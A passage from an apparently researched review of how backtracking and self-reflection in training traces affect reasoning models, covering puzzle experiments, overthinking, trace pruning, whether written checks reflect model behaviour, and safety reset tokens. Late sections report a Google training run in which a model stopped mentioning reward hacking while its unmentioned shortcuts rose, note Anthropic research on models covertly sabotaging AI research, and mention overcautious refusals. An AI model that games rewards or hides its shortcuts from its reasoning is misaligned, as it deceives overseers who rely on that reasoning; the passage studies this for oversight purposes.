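| Sudoku | 10 | 0.0% | 28.0% | 26.9% |

On ARC, backtracks lowered every model's score by between 2 and 9 points. On Countdown, all three models scored highest with one backtrack, and both Qwen models scored lower with three backtracks than with none. A later revision of the paper repeats the Countdown experiment with Qwen3.5-2B, a model from 2026. The model scored 35.2% with no backtracks, 47.6% with one, 32.1% with two and 29.3% with three.

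The Sudoku results are more erratic. The smaller Qwen model scored zero with both one and ten backtracks, although the other two models did well on the same data. RL probably broke down in those two runs, so the zeros are weak evidence about the traces. Llama did best with ten backtracks, but only by 1.7 points. The results support using several backtracks on Sudoku, but not a particular number.

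Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracking. They class ARC as the easiest of their three tasks, but before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved only 1.8% of the ARC puzzles, 0.4% of the Countdown puzzles and no Sudokus. All three tasks were hard for the model, and they differ mainly in how much search they require. Three tasks are also too few to establish a general rule.

Without any SFT, RL brought the same model to 23.4% on ARC, 47.9% on Countdown and zero on Sudoku, where the reward never rose above the 0.1 given for format. Compared with RL alone, direct traces added 67 points on ARC, probably because they spell out the transformation rules, but lowered the Countdown score by 9 points. With RL alone, the model had learned to backtrack on Countdown in a disorderly way, and the direct traces may have suppressed that.

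A model may also backtrack more often than its training examples do. A Countdown example with one backtrack takes fewer than 200 tokens, but the 3B model trained on such examples wrote about 800 tokens per puzzle, so it presumably backtracked many times. The model trained on direct solutions wrote about 109 tokens per puzzle.

### Wrong traces and mismatched traces

Cai and colleagues also tested traces that the models had written themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with RL on each of eight tasks, collected its traces, fine-tuned a fresh copy on them and repeated the RL. On most tasks, wrong traces prepared the model about as well as correct ones, as Gandhi and colleagues had found. With the 7B model on Countdown, the two versions finished at 37.5% and 40.5%. The method failed on Sudoku because the first model never solved a puzzle, so there were no correct traces to collect.

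Next they took the best backtracking data and shuffled it, so that each question came with another question's trace and answer. RL then achieved almost nothing. On Countdown and ARC, the reward rose slightly during the first 60 to 80 updates and then stalled.

In one printed example, the model trained on shuffled traces abandons a calculation, returns to an earlier step and writes that its new result matches the problem, but then gives a different expression as its final answer. It had learned what backtracking looks like without learning to connect it to the puzzle. Shuffled traces teach the model to ignore the numbers in the question, which even wrong traces use. Li and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they replaced reasoning steps with steps from other problems.

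### One long search or many short attempts?

A model that writes 800 tokens per puzzle has an advantage over one that writes 109, which could make seven attempts with the same number of tokens. The original Stream of Search experiment left the same question open. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, addressed it by giving both kinds of model the same amount of computation at test time. (This is a different Qin from the lead author of *O1 Replication Journey*.)

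The models were small and trained from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. The backtracking models learned from complete records of a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before returning to try the next. The direct models learned from only the correct paths in those records. For Countdown with four numbers, the search solved 57% of the puzzles, as in Stream of Search, and the direct model trained only on those solutions. For Sudoku, the search also used seven techniques that human players use, and it solved 98% of the puzzles.

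At test time, the backtracking model wrote one trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model wrote many separate solutions, and a puzzle counted as solved if any of them was right. Equal computation does not mean equal numbers of tokens, because each new token has to be compared with all the earlier ones. Qin and colleagues estimate the cost of a text of $T$ tokens as

$$L\left(F\,T + d\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\right)$$

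where $L$ is the number of layers, $F$ is the fixed cost of a token in each layer and $d$ is the width of the network. For the 17-million-parameter model, one trace of 4,096 tokens costs about as much as 11 separate texts of 512 tokens, although it contains only as many tokens as eight.

On Countdown, the direct model won at every budget. On Sudoku, the backtracking model did.

### Why backtracking lost on Countdown

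One cause was that the backtracking model copied the search order in its training data. Qin and colleagues counted how many wrong endings each model reached before finding a solution. The backtracking model's counts rose and fell with those of the depth-first search, and it tended to solve the same puzzles as the search. The direct model, which was not trained on search traces, solved most of its puzzles in fewer than ten attempts.

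Copying the search in its training data also limits how much a model gains from being larger. On Countdown, the direct model kept improving between 3 million and 144 million parameters, but the backtracking model did not. The search that generated the backtracking model's data solved only 57% of puzzles, and the model was already close to that rate. On Sudoku, where the search almost always succeeded, larger backtracking models did better. Mixing 32 search strategies in the Countdown data also helped the backtracking model, but it still did worse than the direct model.

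The other cause was that the traces spelled out steps the model could do silently. Qin and colleagues shortened them by leaving out one intermediate step of each search path, so the model had to look one move ahead without writing it down. The model trained on the shorter traces solved 124 of 200 test puzzles, up from 102 and about level with the direct model. However, it failed on 19 puzzles that the old model had solved.

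RL then let the backtracking model depart from the search order. After RL on puzzles it had already seen, the model solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, up from 51%, while the original search could solve 57%. The model's mistakes also became less similar to those of the search.

RL affected the direct model differently. The share of puzzles it solved in one attempt rose to about 42%, but before RL it could already solve almost all of these within 64 attempts. Its solutions became less varied, so extra attempts helped less than before.

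The two studies therefore don't conflict on Countdown. Cai and colleagues gave the direct model one attempt and trained every model with RL, which favours backtracking. Qin and colleagues' main comparison allowed many attempts and used no RL. Qin and colleagues' traces also record every wrong turn of an inefficient search, while Cai and colleagues' best traces contain exactly one wrong turn.

### What decides the right amount

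Countdown and Sudoku differ most obviously in depth. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three moves, and a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill. Suppose each decision is right with probability 0.8 and the model notices a wrong one immediately. To get $n$ decisions right, it needs $n/0.8$ steps on average if it can return to the last decision, but $n/0.8^n$ if it has to write complete solutions until one is entirely right.

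| Decisions | Steps with backtracking | Steps with complete attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.75 | 5.9 |
| 50 | 62.5 | about 3.5 million |

With three decisions, the saving is small enough that other drawbacks can cancel it, but with 50 it far outweighs them. Wei and Kim prove a similar exponential gap.

Qin and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the depth of each game. They joined two Countdown puzzles into one, so the player had to reach an intermediate target before the final one. The direct model's lead shrank, and at some budgets the backtracking model overtook it. They also filled in ten more cells on each Sudoku board. This reduced the backtracking model's lead at 38 million parameters, but the results for a smaller pair of models were unclear.

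Depth favours backtracking only if the model can detect its mistakes. In Sudoku, a cell with no possible digit shows that an earlier choice was wrong, but in Countdown a bad first move often looks fine until the numbers run out.

Many separate attempts also need checking to find the right one. Qin and colleagues' comparison assumes a perfect checker, which is reasonable for puzzles. When they picked the most common solution instead, the direct Countdown model did little better than with a single attempt, partly because a Countdown puzzle can have several correct solutions, which split the vote.

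The amount of harm each error does also matters, and that harm continues after the model backtracks. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) took unfinished traces, deleted a failed branch and had the model continue, which raised the chance of reaching the right answer by roughly 8 to 14%. Replacing the branch with a short summary helped less. Abandoned reasoning evidently still influences what comes next, so a long failed branch does more harm than a short one. This may be why the immediately retracted mistakes in *Physics of Language Models* did so little harm.

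Finally, the right amount of backtracking depends on whether RL follows SFT. A model trained only with SFT is largely limited to the kind of search in its examples, so that search has to be efficient. If RL follows, the examples mainly need to get the model to backtrack often enough for RL to improve how it does so.

### Sequential and parallel attempts in larger models

Large models have also done better when they attempt a question several times independently than when they can see their earlier answers. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found this with Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and models distilled from R1, comparing equal numbers of answers on AIME 2025 (mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

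Sequential attempts probably did worse than independent ones because the models explored less. With an earlier answer in view, the models reasoned much more briefly and wrote more similar solutions. On one AIME question whose correct answer was 735, Qwen3-14B answered 147 twice in a row with almost the same faulty argument. Differences in answer selection and input length seem less likely to be the cause. The gap remained when sequential attempts also had a vote or a set of tests to choose the best answer, and adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the input did not lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy.

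These sequential attempts are complete new answers, so they differ somewhat from backtracking inside a trace. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tests something closer to backtracking by extending a single trace with the word "Wait". With a budget of 16,000 tokens, several separate traces gave about 22% more accuracy than one extended trace.

Separate attempts are not always better than sequential reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested long tasks in which each step depends on the previous one. With a Gemma model, voting over many short answers at each turn did far worse than spending the same number of tokens on a chain of thought. This fits the results on depth, since voting cannot replace steps that have to happen in order.

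### Overthinking

Models trained to reflect often keep reflecting after it stops helping. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in six open models in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They cut each trace roughly every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first reached its maximum, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9 points below that maximum.

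The waste was greatest on easier problems, but the loss of accuracy was not:

| Test | Tokens after the peak | Accuracy lost after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| AIME | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 17.0 points |

The losses are probably exaggerated, because Guan and colleagues pick the peak after measuring accuracy at each point. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a question is 50% at all 32 points in a trace. With 16 answers sampled at each point, the highest measured accuracy will be about 75%, so the trace will seem to lose 25 percentage points even though the true accuracy never changed. This error is largest when the model is unsure, as it often is on GPQA. It also places some peaks too early, which inflates the share of wasted tokens.

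Other measurements are lower but still substantial. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five models wrote 41 to 52% of their reasoning after settling on their final answer. *CODA* (2026) describes an 8B model, trained with ordinary RL, that writes long explanations for questions that need a single subtraction.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish wasteful overthinking, which leaves a right answer in place, from harmful overthinking, which replaces it with a wrong one. They tested mainly models that reason about images. Stopping each trace at the first point where the model could give the right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. This too requires knowing the right answer, and it counts lucky guesses along the way as correct. But harmful overthinking was more common on open questions (24%) than on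 multiple-choice ones (11%), where lucky guesses are more likely, so luck can't be the whole explanation.

Ordinary early stopping removed up to half of the wasteful backtracking but did not reduce the harmful kind. Shortening a trace therefore saves compute without necessarily making the trace more reliable.

More capable models may need less written reasoning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises work by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rises and then falls as traces get longer. In that work, the best length is shorter for stronger models. If so, the right number of backtracks depends on the model as well as the task, so developers would have to reconsider it for each new model.

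### Pruning the traces

Several groups have tried removing reflection from the training data. In *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) deleted every verification step from about 17,000 long traces, then fine-tuned two small R1-distilled models on what remained. Average accuracy on five tests rose from 57.7% to 62.9% for the Llama model and from 57.0% to 63.0% for the Qwen model. When they deleted the reasoning steps instead and kept the verification, average accuracy fell to about 40%.

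The gain from removing verification is uncertain. Removing only some of the verification steps lowered Llama's average in all three trials, and more than half of its gain from removing them all came from AMC 2023, where it solved six more problems out of 40. Removing reflection from the data evidently does not guarantee short answers. Removing verification shortened the models' answers by only 6 to 10%, and in the physics experiment by Woodward and colleagues, SFT reduced backtracking but made the average trace longer.

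*STOP* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had two distilled models solve 1,000 maths problems, then cut each correct trace after the first correct answer. Fine-tuning on the shortened traces reduced the models' token output by 19 to 42%. The table compares their accuracy with that of models trained on complete traces.

| Training traces | Qwen, AIME 2024 | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, AIME 2024 | Llama, MATH-500 |
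|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.7% | 87.8% | 43.3% | 87.9% |
| Its own, complete | 53.3% | 87.6% | 60.0% | 82.2% |
| Its own, cut | 46.7% | 86.8% | 40.0% | 87.7% |
| R1's, complete | 6.7% | 27.8% | 6.7% | 43.6% |

Cutting the traces lowered accuracy on MATH-500 little or not at all, but on AIME Qwen solved two fewer problems out of 30 and Llama six fewer. The source of the traces mattered far more, since training on R1's traces severely hurt both models' performance.

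Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) prune more selectively in *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*. A language model divides each trace into steps, labels each as progress or review, and records which steps depend on which. A program then removes reviews that lead to fewer than two later steps, along with any reviews in the last tenth of the trace. This reduced the average number of reviews per trace from 16.8 to 4.5.

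After SFT on these traces, preference training, and RL with a length penalty, a 7B model wrote 43% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy rose from 59.7% to 61.0%. RL on correct answers could explain the rise. Pruning also removed some useful material. A model gave the right answer 99.0% of the time after reading a complete trace and 93.7% of the time after reading a pruned one. *ChainPrune* (2026) merges steps that mean the same thing and reports 28.1% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

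These results seem to contradict those of Kang and colleagues, whose models did better after training on traces with more reflection. The starting models may explain the difference. Kang and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models that had not yet learned long reasoning, while the pruning studies started from distilled models that already reflected a great deal, so there was more reflection to remove.

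### From puzzles to mathematics and medicine

The specific numbers from the puzzle studies are unlikely to apply elsewhere. A program can insert exactly five detours into a Sudoku trace and verify that each one is wrong, but it can't do this for a proof or a diagnosis. Qin and colleagues also trained their models from scratch, while a large pretrained model already has many ways to approach a problem.

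Cai and colleagues ran one small test in mathematics on a model with half a billion parameters. They had a larger Qwen model rewrite textbook solutions so that each contained one mistake, its recognition and a recovery. The smaller model scored 25.7% on the MATH test after training on the rewritten solutions, compared with 20.8% after training on the originals. The rewriting also changed the wording and presumably the length, so the gain may not come from the backtracking alone.

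The general pattern is more likely to carry over to other domains. Long problems with checkable steps, such as programming tasks with tests, should benefit most from backtracking. Diagnosis looks less suited to it, because a medical question often requires choosing among a few candidates, and nothing in the text proves a choice wrong. However, parallel attempts also lose their main advantage in diagnosis, because there is no perfect checker to pick the best of many separate answers.

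HuatuoGPT-o1's traces contain about 0.6 extensions on average, which is closer to the best setting for Countdown than to the best setting for Sudoku. Chen and colleagues saw a gain in a trial with up to six extensions, so their data may have contained too few, but the trial changed several things at once. A cleaner test would keep the problems and final diagnoses fixed and vary only the number of rejected diagnoses before them.

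## Do the written doubts and checks show what the model is doing?

The written doubts and checks only partly show what the model is doing. Some checks influence the model's answer, but many have little measurable effect, and a reader can't tell from the text which are which. Traces produced by verifier-guided extension have a further problem, because they leave out what caused the doubts.

### Where the doubt comes from

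The monologue about the cardiac patient includes a doubt about whether a diagnosis of alcohol damage was too hasty. GPT-4o produced this objection only after the search program sent it a prompt saying that its conclusion was false and that its verification "must align with mine". The rewriting step then made the objection look spontaneous.

GPT-4o's first prompt allowed it to finish only after a successful check. If it followed that prompt, the diagnosis of alcohol damage had already passed its own check before the verifier rejected it, and GPT-4o would have stopped at that diagnosis without the verifier.

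The same applies to every trace with an extension. In the other traces from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote its check without being given a verdict, and the check usually ended in approval. The training data therefore mixes approvals that GPT-4o wrote freely with rejections that it was told to write, and nothing in the monologues distinguishes the two.

### What a model can still learn from these doubts

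The missing verdict does not make the doubts useless. People who train an image classifier also supply the labels from outside, and the classifier still learns to recognise features of the images. Write $h$ for the text up to and including an answer, $D$ for a doubt that comes next, and $V$ for the verifier's verdict. With enough varied traces, the SFT loss is lowest when

$$\pi_\theta(D \mid x, h) = P(V = \text{False} \mid x, h)$$

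An ideal student would thus express doubt about an answer as often as the verifier rejects similar answers. If the text contains signs of a mistake, such as an ECG finding that the diagnosis ignores, the student can learn to respond to them. Its written doubt would then be a real check, even though the teacher needed the verifier's verdict to write the examples.

But the student could also get a fairly low loss by learning only which questions are hard. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 10% of first answers wrong, and half are hard, with 60% wrong. A student that recognises hard questions but can't check individual answers would doubt a random 10% of its answers to easy questions and a random 60% of its answers to hard ones. Of the doubted answers, 53% would be wrong, compared with 25% of the rest. This would look like error detection, although on any given question the student would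 doubt wrong answers no more often than right ones.

The stated reason for a doubt is less trustworthy than its timing. GPT-4o had to object to an answer it had just approved, without being told what was wrong with it. Its objection may identify the real flaw or only a plausible one, and the verifier checks the next answer, not the objection. A student model trained on such text may learn to doubt wrong answers but give incorrect reasons for doubting them.

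Habitually writing doubts could improve the student model's accuracy even if it detects no errors, because the model then works through the problem again. Qiu and Agarwal's models, for example, often recovered from errors they could not identify. In that case the written doubt would be useful, but it would poorly describe what the model had detected.

### Does the answer depend on the check?

You can test whether a model uses a check by changing the check and seeing whether the answer changes. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025; a different Zhao from the lead author of *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*) did this for every step of a trace. The researchers altered the numbers in a step, cut the trace right after it, and added "The final result is" to make the model answer. They then measured how much the alteration changed the probability of the model's original answer,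 $y^*$.

They ran the test once with the earlier text $C$ intact and once with the numbers in that text altered too, which gives $C'$. If $s$ is the original step and $s'$ the altered one, the step's score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\big|p(y^* \mid C, s) - p(y^* \mid C, s')\big| + \big|p(y^* \mid C', s) - p(y^* \mid C', s')\big|\Big)$$

The first term shows whether the answer depends on this step when the earlier text is correct. The second shows whether the step can still lead the model to the answer when the earlier text contains errors. If altering a step lowers the answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.97 in the first case and from 0.40 to 0.10 in the second, the step scores 0.155, the average of the two drops.

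Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH test, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, a model simplifies a trigonometric expression and then verifies the result. Filling the verification with false equations hardly affects the model's answer.

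The score does seem to reflect how much a step matters to the answer. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had it answer from the rest. Its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps.

However, the test probably underestimates the effect of doubts, because a doubt mainly affects what the model writes next, and the test forces an answer before the model can write more. A check that confirms a right answer also has little effect on the answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss some of the ways a step affects the answer.

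In the most telling cases, the model dismissed its own correct check and gave a wrong answer after the researchers had put errors into the earlier steps. The researchers then changed the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They calculated the average difference between the activations for high-scoring and low-scoring steps, and added it to the activations for the dismissed check. At the most effective layer, this led to the correct answer in about 51% of cases.

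They also tried the reverse, adding the same difference to a faulty step that the model had ignored. On problems from the AMC competition, a Qwen model then switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 55.0% of cases, compared with 4.0% when they added a random change of the same size. For a Llama model, the figures were 17.6% and 3.5%. So whether a model uses what it has written depends partly on an internal state that readers of the text cannot see.

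Removing all the reflection is a cruder test, but it accounts for effects on later text. Qwen3-8B made more errors when Kang and colleagues stopped it at its first answer, so reflection as a whole evidently prevents some errors, even if many individual steps have no effect.

### Doubts as a sign of trouble

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found that mathematical traces containing a written change of mind were less accurate than those without one. One might expect the opposite if such changes usually corrected mistakes. The researchers trained three small models with RL, collected more than a million traces during training, and had GPT-4o label those in which the model abandoned one strategy for another. GPT-4o's labels agreed well with human reviewers' labels. The table shows the results on MATH-500, including GPT-4o's own traces.

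| Model | Traces with a change of strategy | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that these changes are symptoms of unstable reasoning and not a mechanism for self-correction. But lower accuracy is also what one would see if the doubts were well founded, because a model that doubts at the right moments does so mostly when it is in difficulty. Patients who get a second opinion are sicker than average too.

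Their analysis partly supports this reading. When they compared traces for the same problem, the smallest model's deficit shrank from 18.4 points to 8.3, so more than half of it came from changing strategy more often on hard problems. The remaining 8.3 points could arise because the changes do harm, or because they happen in attempts that have already gone wrong. On cryptic crossword clues, the same model was more accurate when it changed strategy (20.1%) than when it didn't (9.6%), but comparing traces for the same clue showed no clear difference.

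An intervention gives better evidence of cause and effect. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked the smallest model each question a second time, with an added sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider". On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The gain was larger when the model had been uncertain the first time, as measured by how widely its probability was spread over possible next tokens. On crosswords, accuracy rose by only about half a percentage point.

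For the mathematics result, 50,574 of the 320,000 pairs of responses went from wrong to right and 23,500 went from right to wrong, or about 23% of the wrong first answers and 23% of the right ones. In the earlier formula for self-correction, $c$ and $d$ were therefore almost equal, and accuracy rose only because most first answers were wrong. The cue apparently made the model try again without helping it tell which answers needed correcting.

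This result is relevant to synthetic traces because the doubt came from outside the model and had nothing to do with the particular answer, yet it improved accuracy. Every cue tested prompted the model to reconsider, so the experiment does not show whether the expression of doubt mattered or only the second attempt. The models tested also seldom changed strategy on their own, and a model fine-tuned on thousands of reflective traces might behave differently.

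### Does the model register its errors internally?

A written doubt would be more credible if the network's activations also indicated that the answer was wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for such a signal in QwQ-32B and five models distilled from R1. They split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" so that each piece contained one intermediate answer. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict from the activations at the end of each piece whether its answer was right.

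A probe's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. For an 8B Llama model distilled from R1, AUROC was 0.80 to 0.84 on three mathematics tests and 0.67 on logic puzzles. For a 32B Qwen model, it exceeded 0.9 on AIME problems. The signal was also present before the model had written the answer. One tenth of the way through a piece, the Llama probe's accuracy was within 14 percentage points of its 79% peak.

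A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no training on long reasoning traces, did much worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that SFT on long traces strengthens a model's ability to verify its own answers. This comparison is the best support in these studies for the view that a student can learn a real check from written examples. However, the two models' responses differ in length and style, which may affect how easy they are to classify.

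The models did not fully use the signal. They often kept reasoning after reaching an answer that the probe rated as almost certainly right. Stopping them at that point cut token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy.

A probe that can predict correctness long before an answer appears may partly be recognising easy problems rather than detecting errors. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) note that the MATH problems were public before the models' training, so the probe may partly detect memorised answers. They add that Zhang and colleagues examined only the network's last layer and did not test whether changing the signal would change the model's reasoning.

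Nwadike and colleagues ran that test on a 3-million-parameter model trained from scratch on about 8 million traces of a Countdown-like puzzle, in which a special token marks each return to an earlier position. Because the puzzle is small, a program can determine at every step whether the target can still be reached. Probes could predict whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the trace.

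The researchers then tried to improve the model's reasoning by pushing its activations in the direction associated with correct answers. They found this direction in three ways, one of which optimised it to make correct answers more likely. None of the three worked consistently. In tests on sets of 256 puzzles, the best results with different numbers of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) corrected five wrong answers but made three or four correct ones wrong. The changes affected how often the model backtracked, but not in a way that made it more accurate.

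Researchers may therefore be able to read a signal that the model does not use. Nwadike and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the model uses the signal in a way that adding a fixed direction cannot reproduce. Either way, finding the signal does not show that it triggers the written doubts. To show that, researchers would have to change the signal and see whether the doubts change with it.

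### Changing an answer without writing anything

Models can also switch answers without showing it in the text. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5B-parameter model that reasons without words. It repeatedly passes its internal state through the same four layers, and its output layers can convert that state into an answer after any pass, so Cui and Ye could track the probability of each answer to 260 multiple-choice questions over 30 passes.

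On a question about how starfish are classified, the model first favoured "fish" and later switched to "echinoderm". In 32% of cases, it preferred one answer for at least three passes in a row and then settled on another. In 72% of switches, the answer it abandoned was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with the 33% expected from picking among the three wrong options at random. The model took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

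About half of the switches (52%) ended at the correct answer. Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a switch than in those without, the opposite of what d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found for written changes of strategy in mathematics. Both results are correlations, and they come from very different models and tasks, so they do not show that silent revision works better than written revision.

The experiment shows that a model can revise an answer without verbal doubt, but not that ordinary reasoning models do this between one word and the next. Some evidence suggests that they can stop writing down their checks. In Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiments, Qwen gradually dropped its written checks during RL but kept trying combinations. So a trace without written doubts is weak evidence that the model never reconsidered.

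### What a reader can conclude from a check

People who oversee a model often read its reasoning to decide whether to trust an answer. An approving check should raise their confidence only if the model writes it more often after right answers than after wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and writes an approving check after 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Seeing the check should raise a reader's confidence from 80% to 81%. A reader who assumes that the model approves all of its right answers and half of its wrong ones would arrive at 89%.

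The invented 90% figure is plausible, because most of the reflections that Kang and colleagues examined repeated the previous answer, right or wrong. The training data may add to the problem. Every trace in HuatuoGPT-o1's SFT set ends with an answer that the verifier accepted, so the set has no examples of a doubt that stays unresolved. A model that learns this pattern will tend to sound sure of its final diagnosis whether or not it is correct.

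Visible changes of mind can mislead in a similar way. A monologue that considers and rejects three diagnoses looks like the work of a careful doctor. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's mathematics results, however, a response with a change of strategy was only about 40 to 60% as likely to be right as one without. Readers who treat it as a sign of care would be adjusting their confidence in the wrong direction. (Chen and colleagues prohibit clinical use of HuatuoGPT-o1 because it can still produce false or inaccurate content.)

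Model judges may be vulnerable too. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro list response length among the known sources of bias in such judges, and reflective traces are long. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, a judge without reference answers caught far fewer of a strong generator's mistakes than of a weak one's, which suggests that convincing text is harder to judge. Neither finding isolates the effect of written checks. A cleaner experiment would show readers or judges the same answers with and without a check, including plenty of wrong answers, and measure how much the check changes their trust in correct and wrong answers.

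When Anthropic's researchers investigated models that covertly sabotaged AI research, they treated the written reasoning with caution because it might not be faithful. They also considered what alternatives the model had, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs or when they altered the set-up. Researchers can similarly test a self-check by changing or deleting it and seeing whether the answer changes, as Zhao and colleagues did.

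### When training changes the words but not the behaviour

A recent case from Google shows how far a model's written reasoning and behaviour can diverge under training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for *reward hacking* to a model's written reasoning. A model reward hacks when it takes a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task as intended.

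Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often the model used words related to them, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

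In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning text, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that penalizing the text caused the drop. The effect could differ in size in other models, since Cheng reports that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

Google's model was trained with an RL penalty, not SFT on synthetic traces, and it stopped writing the words but kept the behaviour. Nothing in HuatuoGPT-o1's training pushes the model to hide anything. The risk with synthetic traces is instead that a model trained on written doubts may learn to produce the words without the behaviour they describe.

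Dragan and Popa use the case to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues' RL stage is fairly close to that policy, because its reward depends mainly on the final answer. Their SFT stage cannot follow the policy in the same way, because it trains the model to reproduce written reasoning word for word.

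## Can such data teach a model to recover from unsafe reasoning?

Models can learn to abandon unsafe reasoning partway through and give an acceptable answer instead. The clearest gains so far come from RL and preference training rather than SFT on written recoveries. Researchers know much less about how long the behavior persists through further training.

### A judge instead of an answer key

A harmful request has no single correct answer to compare a response with, so the verifier is usually a *guard model*, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Developers also have to penalise needless refusals, because the guard model would classify the responses of a model that refuses everything as safe. An overcautious model might refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program.

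Unsafe reasoning has no answer key, which makes it harder to judge but easier to recover from. A model that abandons a harmful answer can refuse, explain the danger or offer a safer alternative, while a model that abandons a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one. Guard models can also classify unfinished text, so a program can find roughly where the text becomes unsafe.

### A token that discards the answer

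Safety training often affects mainly the first few tokens of a response, so a model that has begun to comply with a harmful request tends to continue. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) tried to fix this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on "safety recovery examples", which begin with harmful text and then switch to a refusal.

Three months later, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, taught models to withdraw an answer and start again by writing a special reset token. (This Zhang is not the lead author of *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*.) Software removes everything before the token from what the user sees, but the model can still read the old answer while it writes the new one.

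Each training example has a prompt $x$, a safe response $y^+$ and an unsafe response $y^-$. A program cuts $y^-$ at random points until a guard model, Llama Guard 2, classifies the opening $u$ as unsafe. The SFT loss is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(\text{reset}, y^+ \mid x, u) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

As in Self-Backtracking, the model conditions on the mistake but isn't trained to generate it. DPO then trains the model to prefer resetting and answering safely over finishing an unsafe answer, and to prefer finishing a safe answer over resetting to an unsafe one.

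Zhang and colleagues used 1,367 pairs of responses about safety and 12,260 about other subjects. The table shows how often the models answered unsafely on 1,033 harmful prompts.

| Training | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| SFT with resets | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| SFT and DPO | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| SFT and DPO with resets | 6.1% | 1.5% |

SFT alone achieved little because the models hardly ever used the reset token. Llama reset on 0.2% of the harmful prompts after SFT and on 49.9% after DPO. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt, the ordinary Llama model gave at least one unsafe answer for 66% of prompts, compared with 16% for the model that could reset.

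On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness scored out of 10, resets raised Llama's score from 6.68 to 7.12 and lowered Gemma's from 5.20 to 4.96. The models almost never reset on ordinary questions. On the harmful prompts, users would wait about a second longer for the first word of the answer.

A full reset is wasteful if only one sentence of a long answer is unsafe. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore lets the model return to any point in its answer and replace the text from there. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model outputs the type of violation and a token that specifies how far to go back.

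### Starting from flawed reasoning

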